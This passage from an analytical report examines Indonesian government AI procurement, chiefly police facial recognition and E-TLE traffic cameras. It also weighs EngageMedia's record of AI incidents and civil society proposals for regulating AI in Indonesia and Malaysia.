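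The police were the largest buyer, accounting for about a quarter of the larger total or over a third of the smaller one. Together with the Attorney General's Office and the counterterrorism agency, they made up just over half of the ten largest buyers' spending. This supports the researchers' view that the government favoured control and security, at least in the purchases they could find.

### Police facial recognition

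The police bought nine facial recognition packages for 605.83 billion rupiah, about half of their AI spending. The largest, at 150 billion, added facial recognition to the biometric platform of INAFIS, the police identification unit. Three others, worth 130 billion in total, were for the Mobile Brigade, the paramilitary police corps, and their titles refer to surveillance and monitoring. Using facial recognition to watch an area deserves more scrutiny than using it to identify a suspect from a photograph, because it scans people who aren't suspected of anything.

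Seven of the nine contracts cost just under a round number, such as 149.998 or 24.999 billion rupiah. If the round numbers were the budgets, the winning bids were only slightly lower. The researchers worried about collusion between agencies and suppliers but did not examine this pattern, which would be a good place to start looking for it.

Their main evidence against the technology is an April 2022 case in which a crowd beat up Ade Armando, a university lecturer. The police used facial recognition to look for the attackers and released the faces of alleged culprits. Two of the people identified this way were not involved in the attack, and the police admitted that the technology was not 100% accurate. Alamsyah and Razmawardhana concluded that the equipment, worth 605 billion rupiah, "was proven to be flawed". The Indonesian original, *Menelusuri Jejak Pengadaan Teknologi AI oleh Pemerintah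 Indonesia Tahun 2021-2024* (2025), has the slightly milder "terbukti keliru" (proved mistaken).

Neither wording follows from the case. The police bought the nine packages in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and an error in 2022 cannot prove anything about the equipment bought after it. Even for the older equipment, we cannot calculate an error rate from two wrong matches without knowing how many searches the police ran. Only test results could show whether the newer systems are better or just as bad.

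The case is better evidence about police procedure than about the software. Facial recognition software finds faces that look alike, so a match is a lead for officers to check. Here the police published faces without checking them well enough. Better software would reduce the risk of wrong identification but not remove it. The researchers also reported that no officer faced sanctions and that the people wrongly identified had no means of redress. They inferred that the police have no way of correcting such errors. One case cannot show that, but the inference is plausible because Blavatnik School of Government's *AI Use in Indonesia’s Criminal Justice System* found no dedicated or binding rules for AI in criminal proceedings and no mandatory training.

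### Traffic cameras

The police have used Electronic Traffic Law Enforcement (E-TLE) since 2018 to issue traffic tickets by camera. A camera photographs the vehicle, software reads the number plate, and the police send the registered owner a letter to confirm the violation. The study lists 11 E-TLE contracts of more than 1 billion rupiah each, worth 96.29 billion in total. The largest, a 40 billion rupiah contract in 2024, was for a "facial biometric platform" to support the national system. Together with the nine packages above, this contract makes up just over half of police AI spending, all of it for facial recognition.

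In early 2025 the public criticised E-TLE for ticketing a Transjakarta bus driving in its own bus lane and an ambulance carrying an emergency patient. The police explained that the system reads plates automatically and cannot assess the circumstances. Alamsyah and Razmawardhana blamed weak training and technical support, and complained that no officer was punished. The police explanation suggests a design problem instead. A list of exempt vehicles, or an officer checking each photograph before sending the letter, would probably have caught both mistakes, and the police could have asked for either when they bought the system.

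The researchers accepted that traffic cameras have brought benefits in several countries. The Indonesian National Police's *INP Traffic Corps Strengthens ETLE in the 2026 Operation Patuh* (2026) presented E-TLE as an answer to public concern about direct dealings between officers and drivers. This is a reasonable argument, since fewer roadside stops mean fewer chances to ask for a bribe. The researchers also warned more broadly that plate readers let the police track people's religious, medical and political activities, but they took this from a 2013 report by the American Civil Liberties Union and gave no Indonesian example.

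The police had installed 1,641 ETLE units by October 2025 and wanted up to 5,000 by 2027, according to the Indonesian National Police's *INP Traffic Corps Targets 5,000 ETLEs to be Installed in 2027* (2025). VOI's *Manual Ticket Abandoned, Police Rely On ETLE 95 Percent In 2026* gives a lower count of 1,263 and an earlier deadline of 2026, and reports that the head of the traffic police wanted cameras to account for 95% of enforcement.

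In August 2026 the police announced that E-TLE would identify drivers by their faces, using the civil registry, because drivers were removing or faking their number plates to hide from the cameras. The Indonesian National Police's *Facing the Growing TNKB Violations, Police to Implement Face Recognition Technology* (2026) counts 16,812 such violations in the first half of the year and lists hit-and-runs among the things drivers want to conceal. The headline describes the change as planned, but the text describes it as already in place.

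Facial recognition is least reliable when the plate is fake, because the police have to search the whole registry instead of comparing the driver with the registered owner. If the software wrongly matched two different people once in every million comparisons, a false match would be very unlikely in a single comparison, but a search of 200 million records would produce about 200 for each driver. Motorcyclists also committed 77% of the violations, and a helmet can hide much of the face. The police gave no error rate and did not explain how officers would choose among several matches.

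Mistakes could also have more serious consequences. The police can block a vehicle over an E-TLE violation, although Herawati (2026), in *Kena Blokir ETLE, Mengurusnya Bisa di Samsat*, reported that owners can now resolve this at a vehicle registration office. In September 2026 the police were linking every step from the ticket to payment of the fine in one system, according to CNN Indonesia's *Sistem ETLE Dirombak, Tilang hingga Bayar Denda Bakal Terhubung* (2026). That could make enforcement more transparent, but it also means that an uncorrected mistake can affect later steps.

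### The national data centre

In June 2024 attackers hit the Temporary National Data Centre with ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays. The attack took down 282 government services and left people's health records and ID numbers inaccessible. Celios, an Indonesian economic research institute, estimated the potential losses at 6.3 trillion rupiah, more than the study's total for all government AI purchases.

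Prosecutors also investigated how the ministry had bought the data centre's services, which cost about 959 billion rupiah. (The study's English version assigns this budget to a "National Civil Service Agency", a mistranslation.) By May 2025 they had named five suspects, including a director general at the ministry. According to VOI's *Komdigi Supports All Law Enforcement Efforts Related To All Alleged Corruption*, Komdigi backed the investigation, promised to provide data, and said the alleged corruption took place under the previous government.

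This is the most damaging case in the study, but it has little to do with AI. The researchers attributed both the attack and the alleged corruption to the same weak governance. They may be right, but they cited no finding that the attackers got in because of how the ministry chose its supplier. The case does show how much can go wrong when a government stores hundreds of agencies' data in one place, whether or not it later runs AI on that data.

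### Was the spending badly planned?

Alamsyah and Razmawardhana measured the government against the UK Office for AI's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), which takes British government departments through four stages:

1. **Preparation and planning.** The department checks its data, assesses the likely effects on people and asks whether AI suits the problem.
2. **Publication.** It invites bids by describing the problem rather than a particular solution.
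3. **Selection, evaluation and award.** It compares suppliers, including on how they test their models and avoid unfair discrimination.
4. **Contract implementation and ongoing management.** It keeps testing the system and makes sure staff know how to use it.

The researchers kept the first and last stages but replaced the middle two with "transparency and accountability" and "ethics and compliance". These are good principles, but the original stages would have led them to tender documents and bid evaluations, where agencies have to state what they want and why they prefer one supplier.

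The researchers counted the 65 abandoned packages as evidence of weak planning. Indonesian rules let agencies change a plan when their strategy or budget changes, and the researchers agreed that no agency had broken the rules. Abandoning a purchase can be good planning, and the British guidance recommends "go/no go" decision points for this. The agencies' real failure was not publishing clear reasons, so outsiders cannot tell a sensible cancellation from a botched project.

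The low spending on consultancy is also weak evidence that agencies skipped feasibility studies and risk assessments. The researchers reasoned that consultants do this work, so an agency that hires few of them has probably not done it. But agencies can use their own staff, and under the British guidance, teams that lack expertise should try colleagues elsewhere in government. A feasibility study for a new police camera system might also contain none of the 28 keywords. And studies cost much less than servers, so even careful planners would spend most of their money on equipment.

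The researchers' broadest criticism is that the government followed a "technology-as-a-solution approach" rather than Stranas KA. Stranas KA is too broad to test this claim. Infrastructure and data make up one of its four focus areas, and the researchers noted that it calls for data centres. Its priority fields include mobility and smart cities, so traffic cameras arguably fit too. The researchers' better evidence is that the government had built up more than 27,000 applications, many of which overlapped and could not exchange data, though this comes from outside the AI records.

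They also suspected that the police had bought facial recognition and E-TLE without consulting the public or openly analysing the need. They may well be right, but a search of open sources can only show that the police published no such analysis. People can request one under Indonesia's 2008 law on public information, and even a refusal would be informative.

The recommendations are sound, even where there is little evidence for them. The researchers wanted agencies to involve affected groups from the start, publish their reasons for choosing suppliers and abandoning plans, and report regularly on how well their systems work. Technology capable of intensive public surveillance should have to pass an ethical test, a proportionality test and a human rights impact assessment. The researchers also wanted a complaints channel, technical guidelines, training for officials and an independent body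 to oversee AI in the public sector. The guidelines could, for example, require officers to confirm a facial match with other evidence before publishing anyone's picture.

Neither the police nor Komdigi appears to have replied to the study. If the government adopts only one of the study's proposals, it should be the impact assessment, starting with facial recognition in E-TLE, because a search of the civil registry could falsely match any registered adult.

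## Recorded AI incidents and proposals for regulation, 2025–2026

EngageMedia recorded 74 AI incidents in Indonesia for 2025, including two in which a bus and an ambulance got E-TLE tickets by mistake. It keeps this record because it fears that lawmakers without such evidence will write rules that don't fit the problems. It has published one report on 2022–2024 and another on 2025. The cases are also in a public database, the *Media Monitoring Repository of AI Incidents in Indonesia*, for researchers, auditors and policymakers who want to see how existing law applies to them.

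### How EngageMedia counts incidents

The monitors look for complaints on X, Facebook, Reddit, TikTok and Instagram, read news outlets such as Tempo and Kompas, and accept reports from third parties. The first report, EngageMedia's *2022-2024 Media Monitoring*, covers 29 incidents. An incident qualified if AI at least partly caused it, it was of public interest, and individuals, small groups or small businesses suffered a loss, for example to their health, income or rights.

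In *2025 is Indonesia's year of AI-ing dangerously*, Desyana and Nasution (2025) counted publicly reported incidents in which AI had allegedly played a direct or indirect part. Most entries rest on press reports or social media posts, but the monitors sometimes tested a complaint. After a WhatsApp user reported that Meta AI was giving out her husband's phone number as a customer service line, they asked the chatbot the same question and received other private numbers.

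Desyana and Nasution acknowledged that AI incidents are hard to record because people describe the same technology in different words, companies and agencies rarely disclose which tools they use, and victims usually see only the end product. The record therefore misses some incidents and includes others in which AI may have played no part.

The categories of rights come from AIAAIC, an international repository of AI incidents. For severity, Desyana and Nasution combined OECD groupings with parts of the scale used by the MIT AI Incident Tracker. A personal loss of 1 to 50 million rupiah (up to about US$3,000) is an "AI Incident", the lowest grade. A loss of 50 to 500 million is a "Serious AI Incident", and anything above that is an "AI Disaster". The thresholds for other kinds of harm do not match these well. The top grade, for example, covers both a personal loss of US$30,000 and the collapse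 of democratic institutions. For privacy, a breach affecting up to 1,000 people is serious and surveillance of a whole society is a disaster, so a leak affecting 50,000 people fits neither grade.

### The cases of 2025

Generative AI appears in 41 of the 2025 cases, up from 10 in 2024. Many involve deepfakes of well-known people advertising gambling sites, fake medicines or government aid. In one case, the police arrested a man whose videos of President Prabowo Subianto offered social assistance to anyone who first paid an "administration fee". Victims lost billions of rupiah. In another case, a student allegedly used stolen photos of friends to make about 4,000 sexual images and sold some of them.

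Identity recognition appears in 12 cases, up from 3. Five of these involve E-TLE tickets. One motorcyclist received three tickets because thieves had put his plate number on another vehicle. Another got a ticket for using a bus lane, although the photograph showed a different type of motorcycle, and had to contest it in person. Desyana and Nasution attributed six cases to the police, more than to any other public body, and wrote that all six concerned E-TLE. This may be wrong, because the first 68 entries in the case list that EngageMedia published with the Indonesian edition include five about E-TLE and one about a hacker who leaked police officers' personal data.

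Another ten cases, up from one, involve algorithms that set prices or rank people. One ride-hailing driver reported getting no customers for three hours after a single bad rating. Others complained that Grab offered more customers to drivers who paid for a subscription. The companies treat drivers as partners rather than employees, so much of Indonesia's labour law does not protect them. A rule on algorithms could make the ratings more transparent, but it would not give drivers a minimum wage or sick leave.

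The 2025 report was also the first to include environmental harm. Residents of Batam, an island near Singapore, reported more frequent water shortages after 18 data centres were built there. EngageMedia said in a launch post of the same title that the complex would use about 8% of the island's water when fully running in 2032. This forecast is a good reason to plan the water supply now, but it does not show that data centres caused the 2024 shortages.

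### First Wap and WorldApp

In October 2025, Tempo, working with journalists in 11 countries, reported on First Wap, a Jakarta company whose software tracks people through their phones. The investigation found about 14,000 targeted phone numbers around the world. One target was Gianluigi Nuzzi, an Italian journalist who had exposed a corruption scandal in the Vatican. Targets in Indonesia included musicians, academics, entrepreneurs and a Tempo journalist, and Tempo concluded that some of them often criticised the government.

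EngageMedia describes First Wap both as tracking the phones itself and as supplying the software, and does not name the company's customers. Victims would need to know who ordered the tracking before they could hold anyone responsible. Indonesia's 1999 Human Rights Law allows interference with private communications only on a judge's order, and the Telecommunications Law prohibits unauthorised interception. But Indonesia has no adequate rules on spyware itself, which Desyana and Nasution said lets companies operate in a "grey area". Nothing in EngageMedia's account shows that the software used AI, and the database lists the case under mapping and navigation systems.

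WorldApp belongs to World, an identity project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The company behind it is Tools for Humanity, though the database wrongly lists OpenAI as a developer. In Bogor and Tangerang, near Jakarta, its centres offered people cryptocurrency worth 700,000 to 800,000 rupiah (about US$45) to have their irises scanned. Many people there complained that the reward never arrived or that they could not withdraw it. Komdigi suspended the service in May 2025. According to EngageMedia, the service had collected biometric data from nearly 800,000 people.

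Desyana and Nasution considered the collection unethical because the company had obtained consent by deception. The complaints support the claim of deception about the payment, but they do not show that people misunderstood what would happen to their data. A stronger objection is that the data is permanent, because people can't change their irises. EngageMedia found that people had no way to verify that the company had deleted their records, and stopping new scans did not solve this for those already scanned. EngageMedia also noted that the Civil Code's rules on coercion are of little help with a standard contract, because people are free not to sign it.

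### Is the harm increasing?

Desyana and Nasution concluded that incidents were rising at an accelerating rate and that the scale of harm had "worsened drastically". Their figures by severity are:

| Year | AI Incident | Serious AI Incident | AI Disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2024 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 22 |
| 2025 | 38 | 30 | 6 | 74 |

There were 3.4 times as many recorded cases in 2025 as in 2024, and serious incidents rose from 7 to 30. But the typical case did not get worse, as the share of cases graded as serious incidents or disasters fell from 55% to 49%. The number of disasters is uncertain because the table has six, while the case list has at least seven. One of those in the list is Fotoyu, an app that collected street photographers' pictures of strangers and used them for facial recognition. The written explanation of its grade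 describes it as a serious incident, which may be why the table has fewer disasters.

The English report gives 8 cases before the government's 2023 circular on AI ethics, 96 after it and 74 in 2025 alone. The Indonesian edition shows that the 74 are part of the 96, so the total is 104. The English table of deployment stages also has two labels swapped, so it lists 67 of the 2025 cases as occurring before the technology's release instead of after it.

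The larger problem is that a count of public reports can rise without any increase in harm. Suppose E-TLE wrongly tickets 100 people every year. If 5 of them complain online in 2024 and 17 in 2025, the number of recorded incidents will be 3.4 times as high in 2025. The count can also rise because the monitors search more thoroughly or include more kinds of case.

The case counts may not accurately show how quickly harm grew. Four of the five E-TLE cases date from a single week in April 2025, perhaps because publicity about one ticket encouraged other people to come forward. April to June accounts for 33 of the year's 74 cases, almost twice as many as the next three months, which would be odd if harm were growing steadily. Some of the 2025 cases concern earlier events, such as Prabowo's use of AI images in the 2024 election. A dispute over Google Play's payment system appears twice, once for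 the competition regulator's fine and once for the court ruling that upheld it. EngageMedia also reclassified older cases, attributing 15 incidents in 2022–2024 to generative AI in its first report but only 11 in its second, which makes the rise to 41 look steeper.

Desyana and Nasution also inferred from the 67 post-release cases that companies and agencies test their systems poorly before release. They may be right, but the public rarely encounters a system before then, so a record of public complaints would mostly describe harm after release even if the testing were excellent.

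Harm from generative AI probably did increase, since the tools became better, cheaper and more widely used, but the record cannot show by how much. EngageMedia could make future years easier to compare by running the same searches on the same outlets every month and dating each case by when the harm occurred. E-TLE would be simpler to measure if the police published how many tickets they issue, how many people contest them and how many they cancel.

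The record is more useful for showing what victims can do. Desyana and Nasution listed ten cases under successful remedies, but four were only complaints or investigations in progress. The other six were the WorldApp suspension, the ruling against Google, a university's suspension of a student over sexual images, and three cases in which the police caught deepfake fraudsters. None of these outcomes necessarily compensated the victims.

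### What civil society groups asked for

Budi Arie Setiadi, then the communications minister, issued Circular Letter 9 in 2023. In August 2025, it was still Indonesia's only guideline on the ethical use of AI, and a temporary one, according to The Jakarta Post's *Democracy under threat as generative AI distorts information* (2025). By then, Komdigi had formed a task force to draft a national AI roadmap. EngageMedia and other civil society organisations (CSOs), including ICT Watch and SAFEnet, took part in four of its seven working groups: ethics, policy, talent, and infrastructure and data.

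The CSOs also made their own proposals. Pamungkas, kristin and Desyana (2025), in *Civil Society Position Paper*, had contributions from 17 organisations, including journalists' groups, legal institutes and the magazine Tempo. EngageMedia's page on the procurement study by Alamsyah and Razmawardhana links to what is probably the same paper under the title "Breaking Boundaries". The paper makes three main demands:

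- **Participation.** CSOs and others should have a meaningful role in governing AI, including through a permanent forum.
- **Binding rules and redress.** The government should combine law with voluntary self-assessment by companies, and give people somewhere to complain when negligence harms them.
- **Control over data.** Indonesia should strengthen its infrastructure and manage its data independently, without letting technological progress harm the public.

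The detailed recommendations include human rights due diligence, data protection impact assessments for public-sector AI, rules on liability, and independence from the state's security agenda. Pamungkas and colleagues also distinguished between those who develop an AI system, those who supply its data and computing power, those who put it into operation, and those who run it as a service. This distinction would help because victims in the recorded incidents often can't tell which company is responsible. If a ministry's chatbot gives harmful advice, for example, the service provider might be the ministry's own IT division or an outside contractor. A liability rule should let the victim claim against the ministry and leave the ministry to recover the money from its supplier.

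*Official Launch* (Rochmah, 2025) reports that the groups agreed on the recommendations in June 2025, and that EngageMedia and ICT Watch handed the paper to Komdigi on 6 August. Komdigi gave a "positive response", but the post does not mention any commitment.

Later that month, EngageMedia, the Centre for Independent Journalism, Oxfam and the Wikimedia Foundation brought officials from Indonesia and Malaysia together with CSOs at the DRAPAC assembly. Rochmah (2025) reported in *DRAPAC25* that Henke Yunkins, of the Indonesian task force, described AI as a means to an end, a view close to Tan's. Darmain Segaran, of Malaysia's National AI Office, said his office expected to launch a roadmap and a regulatory framework by September. The CSOs asked for transparency, human oversight, risk assessments, an independent oversight institution, redress through the courts, and a working group that included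 different ethnic groups and communities.

A longer Malaysian paper, *Leading Regional AI Governance* (Naidu and kristin, 2025), develops these points. Its second author, kristin, also co-wrote the Indonesian paper. Sinar Project, a Malaysian group, contributed to the paper and hosts it, and Tan, by then at the Khazanah Research Institute, was one of its reviewers. The paper starts from the fact that Malaysia's data protection law exempts the public sector. The Home Ministry has used machine learning on 1.2 million criminal records to look for offences that lead to other crimes, and the government has given Google's Gemini to its civil servants. Naidu and kristin wanted the law to cover federal and state governments, and they wanted an independent body with the power to approve, restrict or ban high-risk systems.

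Two details of the plan need work. The oversight body would both approve AI systems and hear complaints about them, so it might have to judge a system it had approved. A separate appeals panel would avoid this. The proposed public register would cover AI systems the government owns, which could leave out rented ones such as Gemini. The register should cover every high-risk system the government uses.

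### Binding rules or cooperation

These proposals would require more law than the approach in the 2025 report by Brookings and AI Safety Asia, which relies more on cooperation and voluntary measures. Voluntary guidance is quicker to introduce and easier to change as the technology changes, and it gives officials no new powers to misuse. In May 2025 the police arrested a student in Bandung who had posted an AI image of Prabowo kissing his predecessor, Joko Widodo. According to EngageMedia, the student had made it to show why generative AI needed regulation.

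The incident record supports arguments both for and against binding regulation. WorldApp stopped collecting data because Komdigi had the power to suspend it, a power that a voluntary code would not have provided. But Desyana and Nasution also wanted Parliament to turn a 2020 ministerial regulation on online platforms into a statute. EngageMedia criticises that regulation in its own database for making companies obey Komdigi or risk their licences, with very little transparency. Desyana and Nasution asked for transparent procedures and protection for victims. I would add court review, so that a law against deepfake fraud does not become another way to remove criticism.

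The two approaches are partly compatible. Pamungkas and colleagues accepted voluntary self-assessments and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. Naidu and kristin wanted stricter rules for policing and welfare than for less risky uses. They disagree with a purely voluntary approach mainly about what happens when a company or agency ignores the guidance. The CSOs have the better case here, because a person whose number a chatbot gives out needs someone with the authority to make the company stop.

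### What the governments had done by 2026

The Indonesian task force published a draft white paper on the roadmap and draft ethics guidelines in August 2025. *Indonesia Launches Public Consultation on National AI Roadmap and Ethics Guidelines* (Werner, 2025) reports that Komdigi received more than 400 submissions in a consultation that closed on 22 August. Both documents were still awaiting final sign-off in May 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *Energizing Indonesia's rise as an AI contender* (2026). It is unclear whether the government has approved them since. Even if it has, a roadmap would not by itself give people an enforceable right to redress.

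Naidu and kristin cited a July 2025 press report that Malaysia was aiming for an AI law by 2026. It is unclear whether Malaysia has met that target.

Neither government appears to have turned any of the CSOs' demands into law. Indonesia's roadmap comes closest on participation, as the OECD describes it as relying on coordination among government, academia, industry and civil society. The position paper probably did not cause this, because Komdigi received it at about the time the draft came out. The CSOs' seats in the working groups are a more likely influence. Indonesia's planned data protection agency would meet part of the demand for independent oversight, but the 2022 PDP Law already required it.
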